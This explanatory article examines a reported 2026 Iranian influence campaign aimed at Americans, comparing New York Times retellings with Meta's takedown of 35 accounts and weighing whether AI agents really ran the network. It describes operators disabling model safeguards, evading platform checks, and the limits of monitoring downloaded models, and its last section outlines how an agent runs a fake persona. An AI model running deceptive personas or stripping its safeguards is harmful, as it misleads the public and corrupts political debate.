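# Iran's AI-agent influence campaign on US social media, reported in September 2026

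## What did the New York Times report?

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out online tasks largely on their own, to run networks of fake social media accounts. According to the newspaper, the Iranian state backed the Iranian campaign, which targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as ordinary residents of big US cities and shared memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

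The Times relied on anonymous US officials and on security researchers, according to *China, Iran and Israel Alleged to Have Run AI Influence Campaigns on Social Media* (2026), a Turkish-language article from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. The Times quoted some people by name, but on other matters. Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed where the technology is heading. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explained why open AI models are hard to police. Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Israeli company IntelEye, defended his firm. In Anadolu's account, no named person vouches for the findings about Iran, and there are no account names or sample posts that an outsider could check. The officials also served a government that had been at war with Iran that year, which doesn't make them wrong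 but is a reason to want their evidence as well as their conclusion.

### The terms

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. For example, a government might mock an enemy through a fake account that claims to belong to a woman in Chicago. The person a fake account claims to be is called a persona. Mocking an enemy from an embassy's own account, as Iran often did in 2026, is open propaganda because the government isn't hiding its role.

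An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as operating a website, to reach a given goal. Propagandists had used language models for years to draft posts, but a person still had to open the account, log in, paste the text and answer replies. An agent can do those tasks too. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan covered the report the day it appeared, in an Arabic article titled *US Intelligence Dismantles an Iranian "AI Agent" Network on Social Media* (2026). According to the article, security officials saw the danger of the new campaigns in AI's move from making a fake picture or a misleading post to opening the accounts, producing the content, publishing it and dealing with other users.

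An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Newspapers often call such models "open-source". With a closed model, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, customers send requests to the company's computers, and the company can cut them off. According to Al Bayan, Chan said that a developer has much less power to step in once someone else is running the model independently. Adelson (2026), the New York correspondent of the Israeli news site ynet, wrote more bluntly in *"Particularly Disturbing and Dangerous"*, an article in Hebrew, that no technology company can "pull the plug" on a downloaded model.

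Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can tamper with them, which is why coverage of the report often mentions safeguards and open-weight models together. Propagandists have used closed models too. Renée DiResta, who writes on online manipulation, opened an article for the legal and security site Lawfare by reporting that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. The company that runs a closed model is in a position to notice such misuse, as DiResta (2026) illustrates in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* by citing Anthropic's own threat report.

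### What the newspaper reported of all the campaigns

Much of what the Times reported concerns the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns taken together. It is easy to read those details as being about Iran alone, which makes the Iranian campaign look better documented than it is. The clearest version in English is The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a short Anadolu article that the Pakistani newspaper carried the next day.

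The Times reported that the operators of all the campaigns built their agents on freely available Chinese models. That choice would make sense for Iran. The security company Recorded Future writes in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that sanctions and isolation have put severe economic and technical limits on the country's AI ambitions. Using a model that is free to download avoids some of those limits. But this motive is an inference. None of the officials' statements that Anadolu carried identifies the model the Iranian operators used or explains why they chose it.

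The operators released hundreds of agents, which set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated the messages and the interactions between accounts. The Express Tribune does not report how many of the agents were Iran's or how many accounts the Iranian network had. Its list of platforms is also a joint one, so the Iranian network may not have been on all four.

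The retellings differ on safeguards. According to Al Bayan, officials told the Times that the protections meant to stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating online debate had been switched off in "a number of" cases. Adelson wrote that the operators removed them, without limiting this to some campaigns. *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), in the Israeli daily The Jerusalem Post, reports that developers manipulated the models so that the agents could evade safeguards "designed to verify users". That seems to mean the checks that social media platforms run on people who sign up. A campaign could remove a model's refusals without evading those checks, or evade the checks without removing the refusals. The officials don't specify in any of the three versions whether the Iranian operators did the first, the second or both.

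US officials and researchers counted the campaigns among the first known cases in which agents running on Chinese models ran nearly all of an influence campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating what they posted. The words "among the first", "known" and "nearly" qualify this claim, and because it covers only Chinese models, it leaves open whether someone had already done the same with other models. Officials also said AI had let the operators increase the speed and scale of their campaigns with very little human involvement, Anadolu Ajansı reported.

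The officials and researchers thought the results were poor. The Express Tribune describes the campaigns as "relatively crude" but significant, because they showed that publicly available systems can automate work that used to take many people. In his best-known remark from the article, Crichton told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". He was describing what agents can do, not how well Iran's accounts blended in, and he expected agent-led campaigns to become more common.

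### What it reported of Iran's campaign

Fewer of the claims are specific to Iran, and most of those concern the audience and content of the posts. Investigators from US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security research groups traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed actors, and the two Israeli campaigns to private firms. "State-backed" means that a government directed, paid for or supported the work, which is a stronger claim than that the accounts were run from Iran. Anadolu's two articles name no ministry, military unit or contractor.

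The campaign targeted Americans through accounts that posed as ordinary people in major US cities. The Express Tribune calls these accounts AI-generated. They shared popular memes, criticised the Republican Party, and tagged politicians and journalists to try to draw them in. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

The Times's figure of 80,000 followers counts accounts, not people, and it measures a possible audience without showing that anyone read a post or changed their mind. It is very close to a figure that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave three weeks earlier when it announced the removal of an Iran-linked network. Roughly 79,400 accounts followed one or more fake meme accounts on Instagram, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). If the Times was rounding Meta's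 figure, its 80,000 counts only Instagram followers.

The evidence that Iran in particular used agents is thinner than the headlines suggest. Al Bayan, citing the Times and its sources, opens its article by stating directly that a state-backed Iranian campaign used AI agents to target an audience inside the United States. But the retellings give no details specific to that campaign. The reports of hundreds of agents, missing safeguards and near-complete automation all come from the joint account of the Iranian and Israeli operations. The Israeli company IntelEye described its own set-up to the newspaper, so the retellings include which model its agents ran on and how many accounts they had.

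The Chinese campaign tried similar methods, but the Times gave no details of its extent, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

### How the retellings blurred the line

Within a day, summaries of the story had appeared around the world, and some attributed facts about one campaign to another. The number of accounts was misapplied most widely. Anadolu uses "thousands" only for IntelEye's accounts, and even that is generous, since Sellek told the Times that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts his company had bought worked. The Jerusalem Post opens by crediting Iran, China and the Israeli groups together with "thousands of fake accounts", but gives Sellek's much lower figure near the end of the same article.

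Some other reports left out the Israelis. A technology site ran a copy of an Indian outlet's summary under the title *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), followed by the words "How Iran and China used them". Readers who stopped there would have thought that Iran had used thousands of fake accounts, which nobody had reported. The wording of the Hebrew summary above *The New Bot Army* (2026), on the Israeli portal Walla, gives nearly the same impression. It says that agents set up and ran thousands of fake accounts "while the Iranian network posed as American citizens", so readers would naturally take the Iranian network as an example. Adelson likewise wrote of networks of thousands of fictitious profiles, under a headline about Iran's "bot army".

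The name of the AI model spread in the same way. Al Bayan and The Jerusalem Post mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models are widely used, because IntelEye admitted to using its model. Fialkov (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek's AI Agents*, in the Israeli trade magazine People & Computers, that Iran and China had also switched to DeepSeek. That could be true, but nothing in the fuller retellings supports it, and "Chinese open-weight models" includes many products besides DeepSeek's.

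Other outlets made stronger claims about novelty and autonomy. "Among the first known cases" became "the first time" in Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish article, although the agency kept the qualification in English. The Jerusalem Post wrote "one of the first times" in the text but "First time" in the subheading above it, and changed nearly the whole process to "every stage". Adelson went furthest, calling the campaigns "fully autonomous" and saying they no longer needed a human operator in the background, but wrote two sentences later that the agents worked "almost" without human involvement. The distinction matters because someone chose the target country, the personas and the party to criticise, and a reader who takes "fully autonomous" literally will think the software made those choices.

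The retellings also differ, in a smaller way, in how they describe the posts. The Express Tribune says the agents published "posts about politics and current events", The Jerusalem Post says they published "false information" on those subjects, and the Turkish version calls the content misleading. Judging by the retellings, the Times reported that the Iranian accounts posted memes and partisan opinion. The deception was about who was posting. An American could sincerely hold all the same views, and a meme against the Republican Party need not contain a false statement.

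The most misleading change is in Al Bayan's headline, which announced that US intelligence had dismantled the Iranian network. The article itself describes no takedown by anyone. Anadolu reported only that the intelligence agencies had investigated the activity and helped to trace it, and Meta carried out the removal that became public in August. Al Bayan also wrote that the Iranian campaign worried the officials and researchers most, a ranking that appears in neither of Anadolu's articles.

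Two headlines also implied that the Israeli government ran campaigns that belonged to two private companies. The Russian-language site Israelinfo used the headline "China, Iran and Israel are building autonomous armies of bots for online propaganda", though its article more modestly described these as first and "still crude" attempts. Anadolu's Turkish headline made the same error, but a subheading halfway down the article clarified that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing, while the Israeli ones belonged to private firms.

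### War and an election

The Iranian accounts were active during a year of war. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were fighting Iran, and Iran was trying to influence foreign opinion. Tuquero (2026) reported for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact that Iran released AI-generated images through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to spread favourable messages. Some of the effort was open. When President Trump demanded, with expletives, that Tehran open the Strait of Hormuz, the reply was "We've lost the keys". An analyst writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the joke as part of a broader strategy of satirical memes, AI-generated videos and sarcastic pile-ons, meant partly to make Americans more reluctant to support military action, and called the strategy "not fundamentally deceptive". *Tapping into America's Distaste for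 Forever Wars*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, tracked Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky and similarly judged that Iran was apparently addressing Western audiences to undermine support for the war.

A network of fake Americans posting memes against the president's party fits this pattern well. Unlike with the jokes about the strait, readers could not know that the memes came from Iran. The reported facts don't show whether the operators meant to weaken support for the war, hurt the Republicans or build an audience for later use.

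The report came out less than seven weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. According to Adelson, officials in Washington feared above all that someone would use the new technology to influence American opinion before the vote. Also in September, Britain's Telegraph reported that Iranian officials had acknowledged efforts to recruit operatives and set up cyber teams able to get into election-related systems, according to a summary in The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations* (2026). The summary does not connect these efforts to the meme accounts, which are a different kind of activity.

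The Times placed the fake Americans' activity in the first half of the year, which ended four months before the midterms. Their criticism of one party makes it plausible that they were trying to influence that vote, but the only accounts The Express Tribune describes as discussing a coming election are IntelEye's, and that election was Israel's. The fear about November was that others might use the same tools next.

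No Iranian reply to the September report has surfaced in English or Persian news coverage, though Iran sometimes answers American reporting through its mission to the United Nations. *Iran's UN mission* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's English-language service, PressTV, reports that on 17 November the mission dismissed US media stories on two other subjects, Iran's water infrastructure and an alleged plan to use unconventional weapons in Washington.

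## Whom did the fake accounts address, and what did they say?

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the fullest public description of a network that fits the newspaper's account. Meta released the report on 27 August, three weeks before the newspaper's story. Two paragraphs of it describe Facebook and Instagram accounts that people in Iran used to address Americans. The details here come from the report, except for some that Meta gave only to Axios. The next section gives the reasons for treating this network as the one in the newspaper's story.

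Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers, and Meta gave no follower count for the Facebook accounts. The network was small compared with an Israeli influence-for-hire network in the same report, which had 1,044 Instagram accounts. But it had more followers per Instagram account than a different Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, which had 96 Instagram accounts and about 77,200 followers. These counts don't measure how many of the followers were real Americans.

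Meta removed the accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities. It bans such networks for their deception, whatever they post, so the removal was not a judgement on the memes.

### Activists, students and graphic designers

The operators posed as people living in the United States. Meta's examples are activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Meta doesn't say how many personas there were or why the operators chose these cities.

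The operators may have chosen these occupations because each gives a person a reason to post about politics. Being a graphic designer would also explain a steady supply of polished images, some of which the operators had made with AI, according to Meta. This account of their reasoning is a guess, but Iranian networks do seem to fit their characters to the audience. In Africa, according to the same report, one network used fake researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, and overlaid pictures of local people with activist symbols to win trust.

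The personas Meta describes were meant to pass as ordinary residents with opinions. None was a public figure or claimed any special authority. The operators also hid their location by technical means, because logging in from Tehran would soon have exposed a supposed San Diego designer as fake.

### Meme accounts and approaches to public figures

Meta reports that the operators also used the personas to manage "civic meme accounts". A meme account posts jokes and captioned images on a theme, often without showing who runs it. Meta doesn't define "civic", but elsewhere in the report it contrasts political content with "non-civic patriotic advertisements", so the memes were presumably about politics and public affairs.

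This arrangement probably helped the campaign by giving each meme account an apparent owner. An American who wondered who was behind the jokes could find a supposed student or activist, and a politician who received a message from the account could be referred to that person. Meta doesn't say this explicitly, and it doesn't say how many of the 31 Instagram accounts were personas and how many were meme accounts. Axios says the meme accounts had 79,400 followers, while Meta gives that figure for all the Instagram accounts together.

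The operators then tried to involve people who already had an audience by tagging real journalists and politicians in their posts. Instagram normally notifies people who are tagged. According to Meta, the operators did this to "solicit content collaboration". Axios reports that they also sent such proposals by direct message to well-known political figures and news outlets.

Neither Meta nor Axios explains what a collaboration would have involved. The operators may have wanted to use an Instagram feature that lets two accounts publish a single post together, which appears on both profiles and is visible to both sets of followers. Or they may have hoped for something looser, such as a politician reposting a meme. Either would have helped a small account reach a much larger account's audience and gain some of its credibility. Meta reported advertising by five of the other eight networks in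 its case studies but mentions none by this one, and outreach would have been a way to find new viewers without paying for them.

A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the attempts at collaboration succeeded. The spokesperson's statement doesn't cover whether a journalist ever replied to a message or shared a meme without being asked. Neither Meta nor Axios names the people the operators approached, and their party isn't public. Democrats and commentators critical of the Republicans would have been the natural partners for anti-Republican memes, but that is an inference from the content.

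Al Bayan, an Emirati paper that retold the Times story, said the accounts joined political discussions and commented on posts by journalists and politicians. Commenting is an easier way to reach someone's readers than a joint post because it doesn't require that person's cooperation. Meta's case study mentions tagging and contact with "authentic American users" but not comments. Al Bayan may have taken the detail about comments from the Times, or it may have loosely paraphrased the tagging.

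### What the posts were about

Meta says the posts focused on American politics and lists three subjects: anti-Republican views, the Israel-Palestine conflict and immigration. It does not say which side the accounts took on the last two, referring only to "messaging" about them. The accounts may have favoured the Palestinians and opposed the administration's immigration policy, as many American critics of the Republicans do. Meta was more specific in other case studies, describing "pro-Hamas activism" in the Iranian network aimed at Africa and "anti-immigrant" campaigns in the Israeli one.

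Anti-Republican content was only part of the political material, since Meta introduces it with the word "including". The proportions are unknown. Meta's description would fit a network that posted mostly about Gaza or one that posted mostly about Congress.

Meta's list of subjects doesn't include the war between the United States and Iran, which is surprising because the war began on 28 February 2026 and Meta's report mainly covers the first half of the year. Some of the memes against Republicans may well have been about the war, and "American politics" is broad enough to include it. But if the accounts had openly taken Iran's side, Meta would probably have mentioned it, as it did when it reported that the Azerbaijani network promoted "pro-Iran and pro-Shia narratives".

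Seeing some of the posts would help settle these points, but none have appeared in the press. Meta's report gives examples from several other operations, including an Armenian-themed persona called Ani, supposedly 25 and living in Berlin, but it quotes no posts and names no accounts from the network aimed at Americans. Axios gives no examples, and neither does *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users*, an article by the Jewish news agency JNS that mostly quotes the case study.

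The best place to look for account names is Meta's *Threat Research Indicators*, a public repository of technical traces that outside researchers can use to search for related activity on other sites. Its index for the second half of 2026 has an entry called "Iran-Based Influence Operation Targeting United States". The index lists only each operation's origin and target, so the details would be in the file for that entry. Meta warns that an account isn't necessarily part of an operation just because it shares or engages with the operation's links. This warning is especially relevant to memes, which real people often repost.

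University archives don't supply the missing information. The 2026 reports listed by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online deception, include one on Iran, Ella Murray and Darren Linvill's *From Texas to Tehran*. It covers accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that the researchers tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite military force. Nobody has publicly linked those accounts to the ones Meta removed in August.

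### Why not praise Iran?

Plenty of Iranian propaganda defended Iran. An Associated Press report carried by PBS described openly pro-Iran groups that made memes for Western audiences, and a post from Iran's embassy in South Africa that showed the Iranian flag with the words "Say hello to the new world superpower". Since those channels already existed, a fake designer in San Diego who also praised Iran would have added little and would have made people suspicious. A fake American is useful because other Americans will take him for one of their own. Nobody outside the operation knows what its planners intended, but researchers who have studied similar accounts offer two main explanations for this kind of content.

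One explanation is that the partisan posts are preparation. In Tuquero's article for PolitiFact, Linvill explains that such accounts join a community, gain influence in it, and then use that influence to push an Iranian agenda and divide Iran's rivals. Meta's David Agranovich described much the same sequence in an earlier Iranian network that the company removed in March 2026. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that network's personas built relationships with American Instagram users before introducing political messages.

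Clemson's research shows that accounts sometimes make this switch. Euronews (2026) reports that the accounts in that study posed as Scottish and Irish people, shared photographs of Scottish landscapes, supported independence and spent months gathering followers. The Jerusalem Post reports that before February 2026 they also attacked the governing Labour Party, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and the royal family. Within 24 hours of the start of the war, they were posting Iranian propaganda about it. After Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died, some praised him as a martyr.

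The American meme accounts resemble the first half of this story, because they picked a side in a domestic quarrel and attacked the party in power. If the operators were building an audience so that they could turn it towards Iran's cause, the outbreak of war was an obvious moment to do so, but the case study gives no sign that they did. Meta doesn't say when the operators created the accounts, so they may have started them only after the war began. They may also have been saving the audience for later, or Meta may have removed the accounts before the operators could use them this way.

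The other explanation is that the partisan memes were already the message. Iran had an interest in weakening support for a Republican president's war, and mocking his party could help without mentioning Iran. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Brandt interpreted Iran's open memes as an attempt both to lower support for military action and to undercut American soft power, the country's ability to attract and persuade others. The covert memes could have served both aims among a public that CSIS described as "already divided over the conflict".

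An earlier network, tied to Iran's state broadcaster, also took an interest in the Republicans. Some of its earliest activity targeted the party's 2012 primaries, according to the analytics company Graphika, cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Facebook Says it Dismantles Disinformation Network Tied to Iran's State Media*. A Democrat was president then, so an interest in the party doesn't depend on its being in power. Two years later, other accounts in the network used memes, cartoons and a few fake personas to support Scottish independence.

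Every political opinion that Meta identifies in the network it removed in August is hostile to the Republicans. That fits a campaign against the party, or one to win over people who already disliked it, better than an attempt to make Americans fight each other, which commentators often say is the aim of such foreign operations. If that had been the main aim, one would expect some of the personas to be Republicans, and Meta reports none. Iran has reportedly used personas on both sides. An Israeli government study, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found fake profiles on X that posed as progressive activists and Black Lives Matter supporters, and others that posed as "America-first" Republicans, all working to erode American support for military action against Iran. The study came from Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry, which had an interest in the result because its government was in conflict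 with Iran.

Some of the posts probably served Iran's interests directly, while others mainly made the accounts believable, which the operation depended on. Iran has an obvious stake in how Americans see Israel and the Palestinians, and the anti-Republican posts could have weakened a US government that was at war with Iran. American immigration policy matters much less to Tehran. Posts about it were more likely meant to make the accounts sound like politically engaged Americans and to keep followers interested.

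## Is this the network Meta removed in August, and did agents run it?

The Iranian network in the Times's story is very probably the one whose removal Meta announced on 27 August. Whether AI agents ran it is much less certain. US officials told the Times that agents had done nearly all the work in the campaigns it described. Meta, which had the accounts' login and posting records, reported only that some of the content was AI-generated.

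The table compares the two descriptions. The middle column is based on The Express Tribune and the Turkish article from Anadolu Ajansı, and it marks the details that the Times gave for all the campaigns together. The right-hand column is based on Meta's description.

| | The Times, as Anadolu retold it | Meta's report |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Americans | Audiences in the United States |
| Personas | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
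| Public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians to propose collaborations |
| Content | Popular memes, criticism of the Republican Party | Meme accounts, anti-Republican views, the Israel-Palestine conflict, immigration |
| Period | Accounts active in the first half of 2026 | Report mainly covers the first half of 2026 |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400, on Instagram |
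| Size | Hundreds of agents (all campaigns) | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts |
| Platforms | Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok (all campaigns) | Facebook and Instagram |
| Use of AI | AI-generated accounts; agents at nearly every stage (all campaigns) | Some of the content |
| Sponsor | State-backed actors | "actors in Iran" |

### Why they are probably the same network

Most of the matches would mean little on their own, because many fake accounts post memes or tag politicians, and a fake American is quite likely to claim to live in a big city. The follower count is stronger evidence. Meta gives an Instagram figure for seven of the nine networks in its case studies, ranging from about 200 to about 248,000. Two unrelated networks would rarely have counts as close as "nearly 80,000" and 79,400. It can happen, though. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had about 77,200 Instagram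 followers, less than 3% fewer than the one aimed at Americans.

The case for a single network therefore rests on the evidence taken together. If there were two, Iran had two sets of fake Americans with almost equal followings in the same half-year, both tagging journalists and politicians and posting against the Republicans. Meta would also have missed the second network on its own platforms, or left it out of a report that covers much smaller ones. The Times would have written about Iranian meme accounts without including the ones Meta had announced three weeks earlier.

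The dates fit too. Meta announced the removal in August but probably carried it out earlier, since the report mainly covers action taken in the first half of the year. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political Debate* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, likewise gives 27 August only as the date of disclosure. If Meta had closed the accounts by about the end of June, that would explain why the Times described them as active in the first half of the year and no later.

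Meta's findings could also have reached the newspaper's sources. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement. The Express Tribune's summary lists technology companies among those that investigated the campaigns.

The other obvious candidate is an Iranian network aimed at American Instagram users that Meta disclosed in March 2026. According to The Record, its personas included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, and a second layer of accounts amplified their posts. The retellings of the Times story mention neither invented experts nor an amplifying layer. They describe ordinary city-dwellers who shared memes and tagged public figures, which is much closer to the August case. It would also be odd to describe the whole half-year using a network that Meta had disrupted by March. The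 same people could have run both networks, but Meta doesn't say so, though it does note links to earlier operations in its section on Russian networks.

No outlet that retold the story says that the Times and Meta were describing the same network, and Meta's report came out before the Times story. The Jerusalem Post came closest to connecting them, in an article on the Times investigation that quotes Meta's August report on the misuse of AI in general but doesn't mention the report's case study of Iranian accounts aimed at Americans. The conclusion that the two networks are the same is therefore an inference from the matching details.

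Three of the differences in the table do little to weaken the case that this is the network Meta removed. The figures for agents and the list of platforms cover four campaigns, so they don't conflict with a network of 35 accounts on two platforms. The difference over the sponsor could mean that officials were more willing than Meta to name one, or knew more. Others named one without any apparent new evidence. Combat Antisemitism Movement called the network "Iranian regime-linked" while welcoming Meta's disclosure, and Axios called the campaign "Iran-backed". The difference over AI is harder to explain.

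### What Meta said about agents and automation

Meta describes agentic AI as systems that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and adapt to feedback autonomously, which is close to what the Times meant by agents. Meta says it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by threat actors, its term for hostile groups, including scammers and hackers. It also says human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still limited how far these groups could automate their work.

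This seems to contradict the newspaper, but "extensively at scale" is imprecise. Meta could have known that agents ran all 35 accounts and still have written that sentence, because a network of that size is small. The statement is harder to reconcile with the Times's larger claim that operators had released hundreds of agents on Facebook, Instagram and other platforms and left nearly all the work to them. Even so, Meta might not have considered a few hundred agents extensive use, given that the same report describes a batch of about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan.

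Another line from Meta's report has been used to support the opposite view. The Jerusalem Post cites Meta as saying that AI is already built into automated systems, which make and spread posts "with minimal human intervention". Meta's full phrase is "minimal human intervention per unit of output", and the report says that developments "suggest a transition" to such systems, not that the transition has happened. Without those qualifications, in an article about agents that work almost alone, the quote reads like confirmation from the company that owns two of the platforms.

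The missing words change the meaning. Suppose someone spends an eight-hour day setting up and supervising a program that posts 5,000 comments. That is less than six seconds of human work per comment, which is minimal, yet a person was in charge all day. Any good automation achieves low labour per post, including the simple scripts spammers used long before language models. Low labour per post doesn't imply that the software chose the targets, opened the accounts or ran unattended.

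The sentence also comes right after an Israeli example, a commercial operation that used an AI service to automate its comments. The passage doesn't refer to Iran, but Meta says it disrupted "multiple networks" that were experimenting with this kind of automation, and the Iranian one could have been among them.

The case studies are more useful than the general statements because they show what Meta reports when it sees automation. Two of the nine mention it, the Israeli case and one about a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria. In the latter, some accounts posted identical messages in very short succession, a sign that a script was posting them. Meta reports nothing similar for the network aimed at Americans or for the other two Iranian networks. In all three Iranian cases, the only AI use Meta describes is making content, such as polished graphics for African audiences and videos with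 AI-generated characters for Azerbaijanis.

This silence deserves some weight, but the case study is only two paragraphs long, and a capable agent would not post identical messages seconds apart. Meta's wording is also inconclusive. Meta writes that "operators" produced and amplified the content, which sounds like people doing the work by hand, but it uses the same word for those behind the automated Israeli accounts.

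The operators connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada, which is compatible with the use of agents. A hosting address belongs to a server in a data centre, which could be running a program around the clock or, just as plausibly, relaying the traffic of a person in Iran who wants to seem American. Meta mentions the addresses only as a way of hiding where the operators were.

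Meta gave Axios the story first and answered its questions. Axios also judged that the tactics "aren't especially novel", which would be a strange description of accounts that software had opened and was running by itself. So Meta probably didn't tell Axios that agents ran the network, even if it knew.

### Why the two descriptions differ on AI

US officials may have known things that Meta did not see or did not publish. A platform can tell when an account logs in, from what address and what it does, but it can't see what is running on the operator's computer. An AI company couldn't have seen the agents either if the operators were running a downloaded model on their own machines. In the Iranian case in Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, by contrast, fake journalists had help from ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI could find and close.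 An intelligence agency with access to the operators' computers or messages could have watched agents at work that neither kind of company could see.

The officials' claims suggest they may have had this sort of access. They said that the agents ran on Chinese models and that in some cases the safeguards had been disabled, both of which would be hard to learn from a feed of memes. In IntelEye's case, however, the company itself named the model, so the officials may have had such detail for only some of the campaigns.

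Meta certainly knew more than it published. Its report leaves out the direct messages that Axios described. Meta could also have left out signs of automation, perhaps to avoid showing operators how it had caught them. Officials may also have kept findings from Meta. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms. That makes it easier to believe that a finding stayed inside the government, but it is only background, and in this case information did pass at least one way, from Meta to law enforcement.

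Later reporting adds little support for the idea that officials had seen Iranian agents. In October, Drozdiak (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that American adversaries had been using ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Her sources included people familiar with US intelligence, two of whom said Iran was active around the midterms. Planning a campaign with a chatbot is different from having an agent run the accounts. Iranian operators could have done both, and her article describes closed models, while the Times's describes downloaded ones.

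The operators' technical records would settle whether officials knew more. The most convincing would be logs of a model issuing the commands to open an account, write a post and tag a journalist. A declassified assessment or an indictment describing such logs would be nearly as convincing.

Another possibility is that Meta saw only part of a larger network. It can remove accounts only from its own services, and the Times also named X and TikTok. Covert networks often use several platforms, and six of Meta's nine case studies mention a presence on others, such as X, TikTok or Telegram. The case study of the network aimed at Americans doesn't mention one, which suggests that the network had none or that Meta didn't find it.

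The follower count is evidence against a much larger network. If the Iranian accounts had also built audiences on X and TikTok, their total should have been well above Meta's Instagram figure, but the Times's number is almost identical to it. The Times may have used Meta's figure because no other was available. A larger network would explain the difference in size and platforms, but not why Meta didn't mention agents on the 35 accounts it examined, unless people ran those by hand while agents ran the rest. A list of linked accounts from X or TikTok would show whether the rest existed.

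The remaining possibility is that readers, and perhaps some of the outlets, mistook a description of several campaigns for a description of Iran's. The Turkish article from Anadolu Ajansı shows how this could happen. When it turns from the campaigns in general to Iran, it describes fake accounts "created with AI" and doesn't mention agents again until the passage on IntelEye. That phrase could mean that an agent registered the accounts, or that a person gave them AI-generated faces and biographies, which was already routine. Meta found some form of generative AI in every network it described, and the simplest use was making profile photos.

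The joint description doesn't fully fit the best-documented campaign, so there is good reason not to apply all of it to each one. The Times reported that agents opened the fake accounts, but according to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek said IntelEye had bought its accounts before handing them over to agents. If the description is wrong about account creation in the one campaign whose operator has talked, it may also be wrong about other stages of Iran's campaign.

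Some outside evidence suggests the same about China. Cyber Security News, a trade site, reports that analysts at the company TwoSixTech studied fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that Russian and Chinese operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of having agents create fresh ones. The finding doesn't cover Iran, and because the analysts were looking at networks of thousands of accounts, they could easily have missed a small Chinese experiment with agents.

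The joint description probably explains much of the gap. This explanation doesn't depend on secret evidence or undiscovered accounts. It also fits the network's small size, since a few people could run 35 accounts by hand. Officials told the Times that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the campaigns, which is more plausible for a company with 1,000 working accounts than for a network of 35.

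It does not explain everything, however. The retellings agree that the Times named Iran among those that used agents. Al Bayan also reports that, according to US officials, China had tested "the same methods", which would make little sense if Iran had not used agents. Unless the sources were wrong, agents played some part in the Iranian campaign. They may have drafted replies, scheduled posts or run a few of the accounts as a trial, any of which would be consistent with both the officials' claim and Meta's report. The public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that agents ran the Iranian network almost by themselves.

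An official or researcher could resolve this by describing the Iranian campaign separately from the others and saying which tasks the agents did and on how many accounts. Meta could help by saying whether the timing and patterns of activity on the 35 accounts looked more like software or people working shifts.

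## How can AI agents run a network of fake accounts?

Running a fake account is mostly clerical work. Someone has to open it, fill in the profile, find something to post, answer strangers and remember what the invented person has already said. Running a thousand accounts used to take an office full of people. AI agents can take over much of this work. Two Israeli cases and several experiments give some idea of how well they do it, but none of them shows how Iran's operators worked.

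### What an agent does

In an AI agent, software gives a language model a goal, a description of the page on the screen and a list of available actions. The model picks an action, such as opening a post or writing a comment. The software carries it out and gives the model a description of the new page, and the model picks again.

Suppose an account belongs to an invented student in Atlanta, and her feed shows a senator's post about immigration. The model can scroll past the post, like it or reply. If it replies, the next page may show the published comment or ask for proof that the user is human. The model has to handle whichever page appears, and nobody needs to write a rule for it in advance.

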